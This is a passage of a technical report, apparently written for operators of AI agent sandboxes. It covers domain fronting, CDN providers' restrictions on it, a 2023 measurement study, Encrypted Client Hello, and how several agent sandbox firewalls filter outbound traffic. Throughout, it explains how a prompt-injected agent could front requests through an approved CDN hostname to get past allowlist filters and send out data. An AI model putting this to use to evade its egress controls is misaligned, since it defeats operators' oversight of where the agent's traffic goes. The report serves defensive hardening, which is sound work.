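| Company | The same on its own network, the contents if it decrypts them, and activity on its computers | Sites and providers its staff can do without | Monitoring software and trusted certificates |
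| Agent operator | The same for the sandbox, and the commands the agent runs | Everything except what the agent needs | The whole environment, before the agent starts |

A censor normally starts with an open network and loses something with each thing it blocks, whereas an operator with a destination allowlist starts with a closed network and loses something only when it refuses a destination the agent needs. If no approved service uses a particular CDN, the operator can refuse the whole CDN without losing anything, even if millions of sites depend on it. The collateral-damage argument fails completely for such CDNs, and it may never apply to an agent that works only with systems inside the company.

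The argument applies again as soon as one approved service sits behind a CDN that allows fronting, because that service's hostname can be the visible destination of requests meant for any other tenant of the CDN. Which providers are behind an allowlist's entries therefore matters more than how many entries it has. Approving one package registry on such a CDN exposes an operator to fronting through it as much as approving fifty sites there would.

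The operator then has to choose between accepting the risk and losing access to the registry, much like a censor deciding whether to block a domain. But the operator has easier options than a government does, and they don't inconvenience anyone outside the company. A company can keep its own copy of the packages its agents use and remove the public registry from the allowlist. It can also move to a supplier whose provider refuses mismatched hostnames.

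Traffic analysis is less promising for agents than it looks. The detectors that Wang and colleagues built were meant to detect tunnels used for browsing, but a stolen access key is small enough to leave in one request. Polling isn't good evidence of a tunnel either, because agents also send repeated short requests for legitimate reasons, such as while waiting for a software build to finish. Using sandboxes built from the same template might help, since they should produce fairly uniform traffic and the detectors worked best in the environment where they were trained.

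Monitoring the client is easier in a sandbox than in an office in one respect, because the agent's operator knows what the sandbox contained at the start, whereas a company may have thousands of computers with different histories. But new software is also normal in a sandbox, which makes an unusual client harder to spot. APT29 had to break in and install its tools, while a coding agent routinely downloads packages and runs programs it has just written. After a successful prompt injection, the agent can produce the unusual client that fronting requires, so removing known circumvention tools from the sandbox wouldn't prevent fronting.

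The operator's main advantage over a censor is that it controls the client before any untrusted work begins. It can install a trusted certificate in every sandbox, which a government can rarely do on every citizen's device. The operator's proxy can then intercept TLS and refuse requests with mismatched hostnames, even if the CDN accepts them.

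## How CDN providers restricted domain fronting, and a 2023 test of the result

A CDN can also refuse requests whose two hostnames don't match, since it reads both and knows which tenant each belongs to. If every CDN did this, approving one site would not let fronted requests reach the provider's other tenants. Cloudflare, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Fastly have all restricted fronting, but at different times and by different rules. When researchers tested 30 CDNs in 2023, 22 still let at least some fronted requests through.

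### Google and Amazon in 2018

Cloudflare was the first to restrict domain fronting, in 2015. Fronting through Google stopped working in April 2018, and a Tor developer noticed first. CircleID's *Google Ends Domain-Fronting Feature Used by Censorship Tools* (2018) quotes a Google representative saying that fronting was never a supported feature and had worked only "because of a quirk of our software stack". A planned software update had removed the quirk, and Google didn't intend to bring it back.

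In *A letter from Amazon*, Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, explains that Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had blocked the app, and that Signal had spent a year and a half getting around the blocks by fronting through Google (moxie0, 2018). This didn't work in Iran, because Google rejected requests from there based on its reading of US sanctions. In early 2018 policy groups pressed Google to change its mind, but the lobbying seems to have backfired. Google's leadership learned more about fronting and began to discuss whether the company wanted to provide cover for sites that entire countries wished to block. A month later Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would stop fronting from working.

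Both accounts can be true, since a company can plan an update and also welcome its side effects. Russia began mass-blocking addresses to stop Telegram that same April, and critics suspected the companies of giving in. If Google kept to its 30 days, it had decided by about March, before the mass blocking began. This is evidence against the suspicion for Google, but not for Amazon.

Amazon announced its restriction at the end of April. In *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests*, AWS explains that malware uses domain fronting to evade restrictions at the TLS layer, where filters that don't decrypt traffic check hostnames. AWS adds that no customer wants to find someone else masquerading as their "innocent, ordinary domain". Its terms already banned fronting, and until then it had enforced the ban by disabling offenders' accounts.

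After Google's notice, Signal planned to front through a popular CloudFront site that turned out to belong to Amazon. Signal's code is public, and people at Amazon saw the change after somebody posted it on a programmers' forum. The general manager of CloudFront threatened to suspend Signal's account immediately if it used other people's domains in this way. Marlinspike answered that Signal's account used only its own certificate and didn't falsify where its traffic came from. That seems narrowly correct, because the client supplies the borrowed name in a fronted request, not the receiving tenant's account. But the dispute over the terms of service stopped mattering once Amazon decided to check the names.

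### Objections to the shutdowns

Tor lost two of the three cloud services that had carried meek. Tor Project's *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* criticizes the companies for giving Tor no advance notice, though Google did give Signal some, and says Tor had no quick fix. Tor moved to Microsoft's Azure, though it had already heard that this option would soon be unavailable too.

The digital-rights group Access Now counted about a dozen tools that depended wholly or partly on fronting through Google. In the group's *Google ends domain fronting, a crucial way for tools to evade censors*, its general counsel, Peter Micek, argued that Google knew the change would immediately hurt human rights defenders and journalists. Within weeks the group went further. Its *5.7.18 Letter to Congress Domain Fronting* (2018) accused Google and Amazon of giving in to repressive governments for commercial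 reasons, and pointed out that they had disabled tools the US government had paid for. In July two senators from opposite parties, Ron Wyden and Marco Rubio, wrote to the heads of both companies (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers call on Amazon and Google to reconsider ban on domain fronting*), but neither company restored fronting.

Psiphon, which builds one of these tools and was on Access Now's list, disagreed with the critics. It had used fronting for years but called fronting a half measure. Its *Why You Don't Need Google's Domain Fronting* (2018) argues that developers had relied on an unsupported loophole, without consulting Google, for a purpose Google's infrastructure wasn't designed for, and that restrictions were bound to come as the practice grew popular.

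Marlinspike was more worried that the big providers might be committing themselves to "network-level visibility into the final destination of encrypted traffic flows". An operator with a hostname allowlist wants that same visibility. Because a company's firewall and a national censor read the same SNI, a CDN can't offer the visibility to one and withhold it from the other, and no technical refinement of the check would change that. Every restriction described below therefore makes allowlists more trustworthy and censorship easier.

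### Microsoft's long rollout

In March 2021, Microsoft's *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* announced that Azure would stop fronting as well, without saying when. Microsoft acknowledged that the technique supports free and open communication, but said that criminals and other attackers were abusing it and that some had configured their own Azure services to do so.

Within about ten days, Tor had set up fronting at another CDN, Fastly, for two of its anti-censorship tools, but it had no plans yet to move a third, meek, according to a message quoted in *Microsoft announces shutting down domain fronting attempts in Azure* (Fifield, 2021).

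Microsoft restricted domain fronting on Azure gradually. From 29 April 2022, customers could have it blocked on their sites, but only by opening a support request, according to a Microsoft email that a customer posted in *How to stop domain fronting on my Azure CDN*. On 8 November 2022, Microsoft made blocking the default for newly created resources only, according to its *Generally available* (2022). Microsoft gave existing customers another year.

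Microsoft then postponed the deadline for those customers twice, first to 8 January 2024 and then to 22 January. Microsoft's *Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services* (2023) attributes the second delay to customers' interest and feedback. Microsoft also added log entries so that customers could check whether their traffic contained mismatches, which suggests that a fair number didn't know. Enforcement could take up to two more weeks to reach every location.

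Almost three years passed between the announcement and the date when the rule covered everyone. In the summer of 2023, Azure blocked fronting for sites created that spring but probably still allowed it for sites from 2021, unless their owners had asked for the block.

### Fastly, and changes in 2025 and 2026

Fastly followed in October 2023 with an email to Tor, which Bocovich (2023) reproduced in full in *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. Fastly said it wanted to stop malicious outsiders from fronting through its customers. It attached a report of the fronted requests that Tor's services had been receiving.

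Fastly planned to start the block on 27 February 2024, but only for new combinations of names. Existing combinations could continue until the certificate involved expired or its owner replaced it. Publicly trusted certificates could last about 13 months at the time, so some exemptions may have lasted into 2025. Fastly's current documentation, *TLS service options*, describes the check as standard and doesn't mention the exemption.

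Companies that buy CDN services have also been restricting domain fronting. LaunchDarkly, whose product lets software teams switch features on and off remotely, announced in *Upcoming Maintenance* (2025) that it was phasing out fronting on traffic passing through its CDN. It scheduled a two-hour trial for 23 July 2025, when it would reject any request without a valid SNI. By then it saw only trace amounts of traffic that would fail. Adobe runs a CDN for the websites it hosts, and its *AEM solution for 421 TLS SAN mismatch errors with customer-managed CDNs* now documents errors for requests whose hostname doesn't match the certificate.

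### Why the two hostnames may legitimately differ

The obvious way for a CDN to block domain fronting is to compare the SNI from the start of a connection with the Host header of each later request, and refuse any request where the two differ. But refusing every mismatch would break ordinary browsing.

Browsers reuse encrypted connections because setting up new ones takes time. HTTP/2, the version of the web protocol that browsers widely adopted from 2015, allows a browser to send requests for several hostnames over one connection. AWS explains that a browser may do this for any domain listed in the same certificate. Suppose a shop keeps its pages at one hostname and its pictures at another, and one certificate covers both. The browser connects to the first, puts that name in the SNI and loads the page. It then requests the pictures over the same connection, with the second hostname in the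 Host header. Because the client sends the SNI only once per connection but a hostname with every request, these legitimate picture requests have a Host header that doesn't match the SNI.

A server can reject such a request with error code 421 (Misdirected Request). A browser can then open a new connection with the correct name, often without the user noticing. Retrying doesn't help with fronting, because the new connection would carry the real destination in the SNI, where the filter can read it and block the connection.

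CDNs would still slow down a lot of legitimate traffic if they answered every mismatch this way, so the providers that publish their rules check whether the two names are related rather than requiring them to be identical.

| Provider | What the CDN checks | What passes although the names differ | First announced | When it reached existing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CloudFront | Whether the account that owns the certificate also owns the site requested | Hostnames in one AWS account | April 2018 | By 2019 |
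| Microsoft Azure | Whether both names belong to one Azure subscription | Hostnames in one subscription, if its routing settings include both | March 2021 | From 22 January 2024 |
| Fastly | Whether the certificate lists the name in the Host header | Hostnames on one certificate | October 2023, to Tor | From 27 February 2024, with exemptions until certificates expired |

Until September 2023, new Microsoft resources blocked any request whose TLS server name and HTTP Host header didn't match. Microsoft then relaxed the rule to block a mismatch only when the two domains belong to different Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *General availability* (2023) cites customer feedback and security considerations for the change, and its *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* still describes the subscription rule in 2026.

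These relationships are all decent substitutes for ownership, which is what an operator cares about. A stranger can't normally put a site into somebody else's AWS account, and getting a certificate for a hostname requires proof of control over the domain. But an account may contain sites that the operator never meant to approve, and a certificate that lists names belonging to two customers doesn't separate them.

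### Why the check is hard to build

A CDN often splits request handling between two programs. A TLS proxy handles the handshake, decrypts the traffic, and passes the requests to a second proxy, which looks up the tenant's settings and decides where each request should go. The TLS proxy needs only the SNI and the second proxy needs only the Host header, so neither has to compare the two. According to Marlinspike, this separation is why fronting ever worked at Google and Amazon.

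Cloudflare also uses two proxies, but its engineers told Subramani and colleagues that the TLS proxy checks both names before it passes a request on. The researchers speculate that other CDNs use a similar design without the check, and that making the two proxies work together would be expensive.

In April 2018, AWS promised a check against domain fronting within "the coming weeks". *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront*, which AWS published the following year, reports that new code for handling fronted requests had only recently gone live. The work was harder than expected because AWS had to tell legitimate domain mismatches from abusive ones automatically, across a worldwide network, without slowing page loads. It did this by comparing the accounts behind the mismatched domains.

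Customers' own systems can also cause mismatched names. Some companies put their own CDN or proxy in front of their provider's, and an old configuration may cause the connection between the two to carry one name in the handshake and another in the request. Adobe's instructions for fixing its 421 errors are written for such customers and consist mostly of steps to make the names match.

A stricter check can also break websites unrelated to fronting. In July 2025, an update to Apache, a widely used web server program, tightened its handling of hostnames to fix security flaws. Hosting UK's *Websites experiencing 421 Misdirected requests after upgrading to CloudLinux's ea-apache24-2.4.64* (2025) reports that some customers' sites then began showing 421 errors. The company held back the update on the servers it managed until a fix came out, choosing to leave the security flaws in place temporarily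 rather than break websites. CDN providers face the same choice with far more customers, so it's not surprising that they phase the check in slowly and grant exemptions.

### How the 2023 test worked

Because providers' notices show only what they intend, Subramani and colleagues tested CDNs from outside to learn what they actually did. They used existing sites, whereas earlier researchers had opened an account with each provider and set up their own, which costs money and takes a lot of manual work.

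The team first needed to know which sites used which CDN. A site that joins a CDN often makes its hostname an alias for a name in the CDN's own domain, and the alias appears in DNS answers. The team compiled a list of CDN domains by hand and searched for them in DNS data from two large academic networks and a project that collects DNS records, covering 20 to 30 March 2023. They found 124,585 hostnames on 38 CDNs and dropped the 0.36% that switched between CDNs during the ten days.

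Each test also required a file to request, so the team crawled up to 100 domains per CDN and kept the URLs of files that rarely change, such as images and scripts. This produced 52,998 URLs on 30 CDNs. The team found no usable URLs on the other eight and excluded them from the study.

Each test paired two unrelated sites on one CDN, a front and a target, and made three requests for the same file:

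1. An ordinary request to the target, to obtain a reference copy.
2. A fronted request, with the front's name outside the encryption and the target's name inside.
3. An ordinary request to the front, to see whether it had the file too.

A test counted as a success only if the second request returned exactly the same file as the first and the third did not. Without the third request, a CDN that ignored the inner name and served the front's own content would appear to allow domain fronting whenever both sites hosted the same file, as can easily happen with a popular script.

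The researchers also excluded pairs that shared a registered domain or a certificate, because a CDN may allow a mismatch between sites with the same owner but block one between sites with different owners. Without that step, they could have mistaken the account and certificate rules in the table for failures to block fronting. To limit the load on the CDNs, they used at most 25 domains per provider and ten files per domain.

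### What it found

Fronting worked on 22 of the 30 CDNs (73%), and on 16 of those 22 it worked for every domain the team tried. The other eight CDNs blocked every attempt, including CloudFront and Cloudflare, which matches what both companies had announced.

Fastly was tested before it introduced its block, and it allowed fronting for all the domains tested. Akamai, one of the largest CDNs, allowed it for 13 of 25. Akamai's 12 refusals came from different servers than the 13 successes, and Adobe's results split similarly between two groups of servers. The most likely explanation is that Akamai and Adobe had installed a check on only part of their infrastructure.

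This unevenness complicates allowlists because two approved hostnames on the same CDN can behave differently, depending on which group of servers the provider has assigned them to. The operator cannot tell which group that is from the hostname or the provider's name.

Six of the 22 CDNs gave mixed results. For three of those, covering 11 domains in total, the response came from a different CDN than the one under test. Those failures reflect errors in matching sites to providers, so as many as 19 CDNs may have allowed fronting everywhere.

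The team also checked whether attackers were already customers of the CDNs. Eleven CDNs, including about 31% of those that allowed fronting, served at least one domain that two or more security vendors had flagged as malicious. Twenty-six CDNs served sites whose domains rank among the 10,000 most popular, so an attacker who wanted to hide behind a reputable domain would not have been limited to the best-known providers.

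### How much weight the numbers can bear

The headline figure counts CDN companies, most of which allowed fronting. Most of the websites the team found were still unusable as fronts, because CloudFront alone served 63% of the hostnames in the data and blocked every attempt. The 63% depends on the search method, which misses sites that join a CDN without an alias. An operator should probably consider the count by company when approving a site on an obscure CDN, and the particular provider's behaviour otherwise.

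For a few CDNs, the team had five domains or fewer, which it concedes may be too few to confirm a complete block. If one domain in ten on a CDN still allowed fronting, and the team picked its domains at random, it would miss the gap about 59% of the time with five domains and about 7% of the time with 25. One verified success is enough to prove that a gap existed, but even 25 refusals can't rule one out.

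The tests paired existing customers with each other, and the researchers reason that an attacker could take the target's place by opening an account. That holds if a CDN treats all customers alike, but CDN operators told the team during disclosure that only new customers were protected by default, and an attacker's account would usually be new. The protection might not have stopped the attacker, because it's unclear from the operators' replies whether it applies to the site whose name the client borrows or the site that receives the data. The count of 22 may therefore overstate what an attacker with a new account could do at some providers.

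When the paper came out, the researchers had reported their findings to only two companies, Fastly and Akamai. Fastly replied that it knew about the issue, had started to block fronting by default in newer services, and handled other cases one by one. Akamai had not yet replied. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining gaps came from technical difficulty or from a business decision not to close them. Microsoft's delays suggest that the two are hard to separate, since the technical change was ready for new customers more than a year before Microsoft imposed it on existing ones.

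Subramani, Perdisci and colleagues presented *Discovering and Measuring CDNs Prone to Domain Fronting* at the ACM Web Conference in May 2024. By then Microsoft's rule covered its existing customers and Fastly had begun its block. Adobe has since documented a check of its own. The figure of 22 describes the spring and summer of 2023, and the number today is probably lower. It is hard to tell how much lower from announcements, because the 2023 test found that some providers had a countermeasure on only some of their servers.

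### What an operator can infer from a provider's policy

An operator approves a site, such as a package registry or a software service, but the site's owner is usually the CDN's customer and chooses the provider. A separate study, *Assessing and Exploiting Domain Name Misinformation* (2023), concludes that a security model that trusts a domain name without considering its provider is vulnerable to evasion. Checking each allowlist entry's CDN once isn't enough, because the site's owner can switch providers without telling anyone.

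The evidence that domain fronting is blocked is strongest for CloudFront and Cloudflare. Both have announced policies against it, and an outside test found no exceptions. The test covered at most a couple of dozen domains on each, but an operator can reasonably treat fronting through a site on either one as a small risk. Azure and Fastly have clear published rules that now apply to existing customers, but the outside evidence is either missing or older than the rules.

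An announcement is much less useful if it gives no date for existing customers. It is useful to ask a provider whether the check covers all customers and servers, how the names must be related for a request to pass, and whether old configurations are exempt. Given the 2023 results, it is prudent to assume that fronting works at a provider that has published nothing about it.

An operator also may not hear about failed attempts. JessieJia (2023) explains in a Microsoft blog post, *Prohibiting Domain Fronting with Azure Front Door and Azure CDN Standard*, that Azure records a blocked request in the log of the site the request was meant for, not the site whose name the client borrowed. If an agent tried to reach an attacker's site by fronting through an approved one, Azure would record the refusal in the attacker's log.

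Matching hostnames don't guarantee that a request reaches the right recipient either. A site's owner may delete its CDN setup and forget to remove the DNS entry that points there. If another customer of the CDN can then claim the abandoned hostname, that customer receives requests for it, even though the same approved name appears inside and outside the encryption. AWS called such cases rare and closed most of the gap on CloudFront. Since 2018, CloudFront has not released a hostname while its DNS entry still points to the old setup, and since 2019 anyone adding a hostname has had to supply a valid certificate for it. Wei showed in 2021, with a technique called domain shadowing, that matching names don't prove whose origin server a request reaches even when no hostname has been abandoned.

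A provider's policy on fronting therefore determines only whether a request that names an approved site can reach an unrelated tenant. If the approved site is a registry on CloudFront, the request very probably can't, but the policy doesn't control who can collect uploads at the registry itself.

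## Encrypted Client Hello and filters that read the server name

Cloudflare blocks domain fronting but offers its customers Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a TLS extension that also hides their hostnames from the network. ECH encrypts the true server name and leaves visible a name that many of the provider's customers share. A filter that reads the SNI can then identify the provider but not the site, even when nobody is trying to get around the filter.

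### How ECH hides the server name

The SNI is part of the ClientHello, the client's first TLS message, which the client sends before the two sides have agreed on a key. With ECH, the provider publishes a public key beforehand, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the provider can decrypt. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, define the procedure:

1. The client looks up the site in DNS and receives the provider's public key and the shared name along with the address.
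2. The client writes an inner ClientHello containing the site's real hostname, pads it so that its length reveals little, and encrypts it with the provider's key.
3. The client puts the shared name in the SNI of an outer ClientHello, attaches the encrypted inner one, and sends the result.
4. The provider's server decrypts the inner ClientHello and uses it to complete the handshake.
5. The client sends its web request, with the site's hostname in the Host header as usual.

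If the client's key is out of date, the server completes the handshake under the shared name instead, presents a certificate for that name and supplies a current key. The client must not send its web request over that connection, but it can try again with the new key.

ECH alone can't hide which site a client visits, because the IP address stays visible and an unencrypted DNS lookup reveals the hostname. It works best with encrypted DNS and behind a CDN, where many sites share addresses.

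In ECH, as in domain fronting, the visible hostname differs from the one in the Host header, but the visible name is one the provider chose for this purpose rather than another site's. The encrypted SNI matches the Host header, so a CDN that checks for fronting has no reason to refuse the request. Cloudflare's *Encrypted Client Hello* (2023) announced the feature on all of the company's plans as a way to stop networks from snooping on which websites people visit.

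### Who supports ECH in 2026

The IETF published ECH as RFC 9849, a Proposed Standard, in March 2026. An earlier design from 2018 encrypted only the server name, and connections failed when the client's key was out of date.

Most major browsers enabled ECH before it was standardized. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) reports that they did so in the fall of 2023, except for Safari, which still has it off by default. Google began rolling it out on Android 17 in August 2026, according to *Google deploys support for Encrypted Client Hello on Android 17* (Moon, 2026).

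Servers are further behind. OpenSSL, the encryption library that most servers use, gained ECH only in version 4.0, in the spring of 2026. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, expects that version to take years to reach the various operating systems.

Cloudflare serves nearly all the sites that use ECH. Hajda and colleagues checked the DNS records of 13.4 million domains in February 2025 and found ECH keys for 1.1 million of them (8.2%). Cloudflare served 99.99% of those. In July 2025, 15.6% of the responsive domains on a list of the top million had ECH keys. Vercel has since started to offer ECH on its own CDN for a limited set of domains, beginning in the US.

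These percentages may overstate the share of entries on an agent's allowlist that use ECH, because Cloudflare enabled it by default for sites on its free plan, and a package registry or commercial software service is more likely to be on a paid plan.

The share of traffic that uses ECH is much smaller than the share of sites that support it. When browsers have no key for a site, they attach random data that looks like an encrypted ClientHello, so that real use doesn't stand out. In 2025, Firefox made about 180 million real ECH handshakes a day over TCP, compared with more than 60 billion that carried only the random data. Even so, about one in five Firefox clients used ECH at least once a day.

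ECH support can also vary within a site. Hajda and colleagues loaded 150,778 ECH-enabled domains in an automated browser. The first connection hid the hostname in 97% of cases, but for 8.9% of the domains, at least one request to the site or its subdomains during page load exposed a hostname. The subdomains that failed to use ECH most often began with "www", "cdn" or "api". An operator may therefore see the shared name for one part of an approved service and the real hostname for another.

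### The dispute over hiding hostnames

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed Google and Amazon over domain fronting in 2018, sought federal adoption of ECH. According to Starks (2026), in *Wyden seeks adoption of encryption tech at hundreds of federal agencies*, Wyden's office identified at least 350 federal websites without it. Wyden warned that a visible hostname could help eavesdroppers identify whistleblowers or track people seeking crisis support. A suicide prevention service for veterans, for example, lacks ECH because Amazon doesn't support it.

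Wyden asked the federal cybersecurity agency to require ECH on public-facing civilian government websites, and asked the White House budget office to make ECH support a condition of federal cloud and network contracts. The second request matters more for allowlists because, if the budget office agreed, Amazon would have a strong reason to add ECH, and many more approved services could end up behind shared names.

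Network operators object to ECH because they use the information it hides to protect people. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, argues that systems for detecting malware and applying parental controls have a legitimate interest in that information. Cisco's *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) Defense Strategies* calls ECH perhaps the most significant threat to network visibility. Cisco has a stake in this because it sells firewalls, but its reasoning is sound. A readable SNI lets a firewall enforce a policy while the rest of the traffic stays encrypted. Without it, some operators will probably turn to TLS interception, which exposes the contents of the traffic as well as the hostname.

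Russia objected to ECH because it could no longer block individual sites. Users began reporting trouble reaching many websites on 6 November 2024, according to Cimpanu (2024), in *Russia blocks Cloudflare ECH connections*. The next day the regulator, Roskomnadzor, declared that ECH violated Russian law. Meduza's *Russia’s Internet censor demands a break from Cloudflare* (2024) reports that it told site owners to turn ECH off or, preferably, move to a Russian CDN. heise online's *Blockade by censorship authority* explains that Roskomnadzor couldn't pick out the sites it wanted to block, so it blocked every site that used ECH through Cloudflare. The Record's *Russia’s internet watchdog blocks thousands of websites that use Cloudflare's privacy service* reports that this affected thousands of sites.

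As with the restrictions on fronting, a provider can't satisfy one side without disappointing the other. The conflict is milder in an agent sandbox, because the operator controls the client and usually no person is browsing. Turning ECH off there still exposes the agent's destinations to other networks, which could matter if, for example, a company is using the agent to research a takeover.

### What each kind of filter can read

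| Filter | What it reads when the client uses ECH | Effect on an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| IP address filter | The same address as before | None |
| Firewall that reads the SNI | The shared name | Blocks approved sites, or admits every site behind the shared name if the operator approves that name |
| CONNECT proxy | Whatever hostname the client states to the proxy | None, but the SNI no longer helps to check the stated hostname |
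| Intercepting proxy | The whole request, if the client accepts the proxy's certificate for the shared name | None if the client accepts it; otherwise the connection fails |

ECH undermines a blocklist more directly than an allowlist. Connections to forbidden sites get through a blocklist that doesn't include the shared name. An allowlist without that name fails safely because it refuses the connection, even to an approved site, but the operator may be tempted to fix this by approving the shared name. Hajda and colleagues found that a single Cloudflare ECH configuration often covered more than a million domains, so approving its shared name could admit all of them.

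The visible name doesn't reliably identify the provider either. Hajda and colleagues found a few ECH configurations that showed a well-known company's hostname for servers on other companies' networks. A filter that does its own DNS lookup avoids this error.

A CONNECT proxy receives the destination hostname before the TLS handshake starts, so Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) doesn't hide it. A client that leaves DNS lookups to the proxy may never receive an ECH key.

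An intercepting proxy answers the client itself, using the shared name if it doesn't support ECH. A client that trusts the proxy's certificate for that name can safely retry without ECH, which reveals the real hostname to the proxy.

Future versions of ECH could make SNI filters much less useful. Ristić points out that a fixed shared name is easy to block, and that ideally browsers would pick a visible name at random from all the domains at the same provider. A connection might then show an SNI filter an approved hostname while going to a different site. No widely used browser does this today, but operators who rely on the SNI should watch for it.

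### What operators can do about ECH

The bluntest option is to refuse ECH connections. The firewall maker Fortinet documents a setting that blocks them, which is meant to make the client fall back to a readable ClientHello. But Rescorla and colleagues forbid that fallback unless the client has first connected to a server that proves it owns the shared name. Otherwise, anyone able to drop packets could force the client to reveal the hostname. A client that follows their standard will lose the connection, much as Russian users lost access to Cloudflare's sites.

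The operator also has to distinguish real ECH from the random data that browsers send in the ECH extension to ordinary sites. A rule that refused every ClientHello with the extension would block connections to those sites too. Matching the provider's shared name is more precise, but requires the operator to keep track of the names that providers use.

Fortinet's other option is to remove the ECH key from DNS answers. The client then sends the real hostname in the SNI, and approved sites keep working. Clients could detect the change if the site had signed its DNS records, but Hajda and colleagues found signatures on only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records. Fortinet supports both options only when its firewall works as a proxy.

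Removing keys requires control over every DNS lookup, including encrypted ones. This is difficult in an office but easier in a sandbox, where the allowlist can already exclude outside DNS services. The standard also lets a client have a key in advance, so the operator still needs to refuse any remaining ECH connections. Combining the two measures is probably the easiest solution for most agent sandboxes.

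Rescorla and colleagues also suggest that companies turn ECH off through the settings of the devices they manage. This takes little effort for a browser that follows the setting. It is less reliable for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because those programs may not follow the setting, and Go, a common programming language, already includes ECH in its encryption library.

Operators can instead require all traffic to go through an explicit proxy, such as a CONNECT proxy. The filter can then read a hostname without decrypting the traffic, but Vercel warns that requiring an HTTP proxy breaks other protocols, including those of the Redis and Postgres databases. A proxy also adds delay. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* cites benchmarks in which a proxy added 3 milliseconds to a typical request and 20 to slower ones. That is trivial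 for one request but adds up when an agent makes hundreds in sequence.

Ristić suggests that companies may need to combine control of DNS with TLS interception, which has the drawbacks that GitHub acknowledges.

### What sandbox vendors have published about ECH

Blaxel, which sells agent sandboxes, warns that ECH creates a "blind spot" for filters that read the SNI. The rest of its advice is general, and it doesn't explain how its own filter handles connections that use ECH.

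Tensorlake is more specific. Its proxy treats an encrypted ClientHello as having no readable hostname, rather than a partial one. Under an allowlist, traffic with no hostname evidence can pass only if a rule allows its IP address. This is a sensible default, but Tensorlake doesn't explain how the proxy distinguishes a genuine encrypted ClientHello from the random data that browsers send. If it doesn't, it could block a browser's ordinary connections to approved sites.

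Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, last updated in September 2026, describes a filter that matches HTTPS traffic by SNI, but it doesn't mention ECH. If a client used ECH to reach an approved site on Vercel's own CDN, the SNI that the firewall reads could therefore be a name that isn't on the allowlist.

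## What four agent sandboxes check, and what their documentation concedes

Vercel doesn't discuss ECH, but it acknowledges that its firewall doesn't prevent domain fronting by default. Anthropic warns of much the same weakness in Claude Code. GitHub doesn't list domain fronting among its firewall's known limitations. Docker's *Network policies* warns about fronting, but for a version of Docker Sandboxes that the company has since replaced.

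Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, and its sandbox restricts the shell commands Claude runs there. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. GitHub's Agentic Workflow Firewall restricts agents that run in automated software builds. Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code in virtual machines on Vercel's cloud.

### How traffic reaches the filter

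All four sandboxes run the filter outside the environment that holds the agent's code, so the code can't rewrite the rules. They differ in how they route traffic to the filter.

Claude Code blocks every network route except its proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network, and on macOS the operating system by default blocks connections to anything except the proxy. Claude Code uses standard settings to direct programs to the proxy. Programs that ignore these settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host. This is safe but inconvenient, and Anthropic suggests running such programs outside the sandbox, where no network filter applies.

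GitHub and Vercel redirect traffic instead, so programs don't need to know about the filter. In GitHub's design, the agent and the proxy run in separate containers. Rules in the agent's container send web traffic to the proxy, and rules on the host machine drop any traffic that would bypass it. GitHub counts the proxy and the two sets of rules as three enforcement points, and says an attacker must defeat all three to exfiltrate data. This slightly overstates the protection, because the two sets of rules only make sure that traffic goes through the proxy. A request that passes the proxy's hostname check faces no further check.

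According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, traffic goes through a forward proxy if the client is configured to use one, and through a transparent proxy if it isn't. Both proxies enforce the network policy.

Some agent actions never reach these filters. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and the helper programs that give Claude extra tools run with the user's full access. Docker's *Architecture* says that such local helper programs also run on the host rather than in the virtual machine. To put one filter around all of Claude Code, an operator has to run the whole process in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends.

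### Which hostname the filter trusts

Claude Code, GitHub and Vercel allow or block a connection based on a hostname that the client supplies. Claude Code's proxy uses the hostname the client asks it to connect to. GitHub's proxy uses either that hostname or the SNI, and Vercel's firewall uses the SNI.

Vercel picked the SNI because it considers IP addresses too widely shared and an HTTP proxy too disruptive to database traffic. It argues that reading the TLS handshake covers all the relevant cases, since nearly all internet traffic now uses TLS. But the firewall can't filter unencrypted web traffic by domain, so the operator must approve it by IP address. Vercel also had to write special handling for Postgres, which starts TLS only after the connection is open.

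Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox can potentially use "domain fronting or similar techniques" to reach hosts outside the allowlist, because its proxy trusts the hostname the client provides and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Vercel similarly says that an allowlist restricts the hostname a connection negotiates, but not which application serves the request.

Vercel adds that many providers reject mismatched requests. This is true of the largest ones, though most of the CDNs that Subramani and colleagues tested in 2023 accepted at least some. Vercel advises approving narrow, single-purpose hostnames on infrastructure that hosts nobody else's sites. An operator can do that for a company's own server, but hardly for a public package registry, because the registry's owner chooses the CDN.

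AWS gives a similar warning about agents on Bedrock AgentCore, its agent-hosting service. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* shows how to route an agent's traffic through AWS Network Firewall, which reads the SNI. It warns that a client could get past the domain rules by manipulating the SNI or the Host header. For high-security uses, AWS suggests also adding IP rules for critical blocked destinations or filtering DNS. These measures would do little against fronting, because a fronted request looks up an approved hostname and connects to an address that the approved site uses.

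As of February 2026, GitHub listed three known limitations: the agent can read any file, the firewall blocks non-web protocols instead of filtering them, and each build has its own list. GitHub didn't list domain fronting, but that doesn't mean the firewall prevents it. The default mode sees only the domain and port, according to GitHub's comparison of its two modes, so it can't compare the SNI with the Host header.

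### When the filters decrypt

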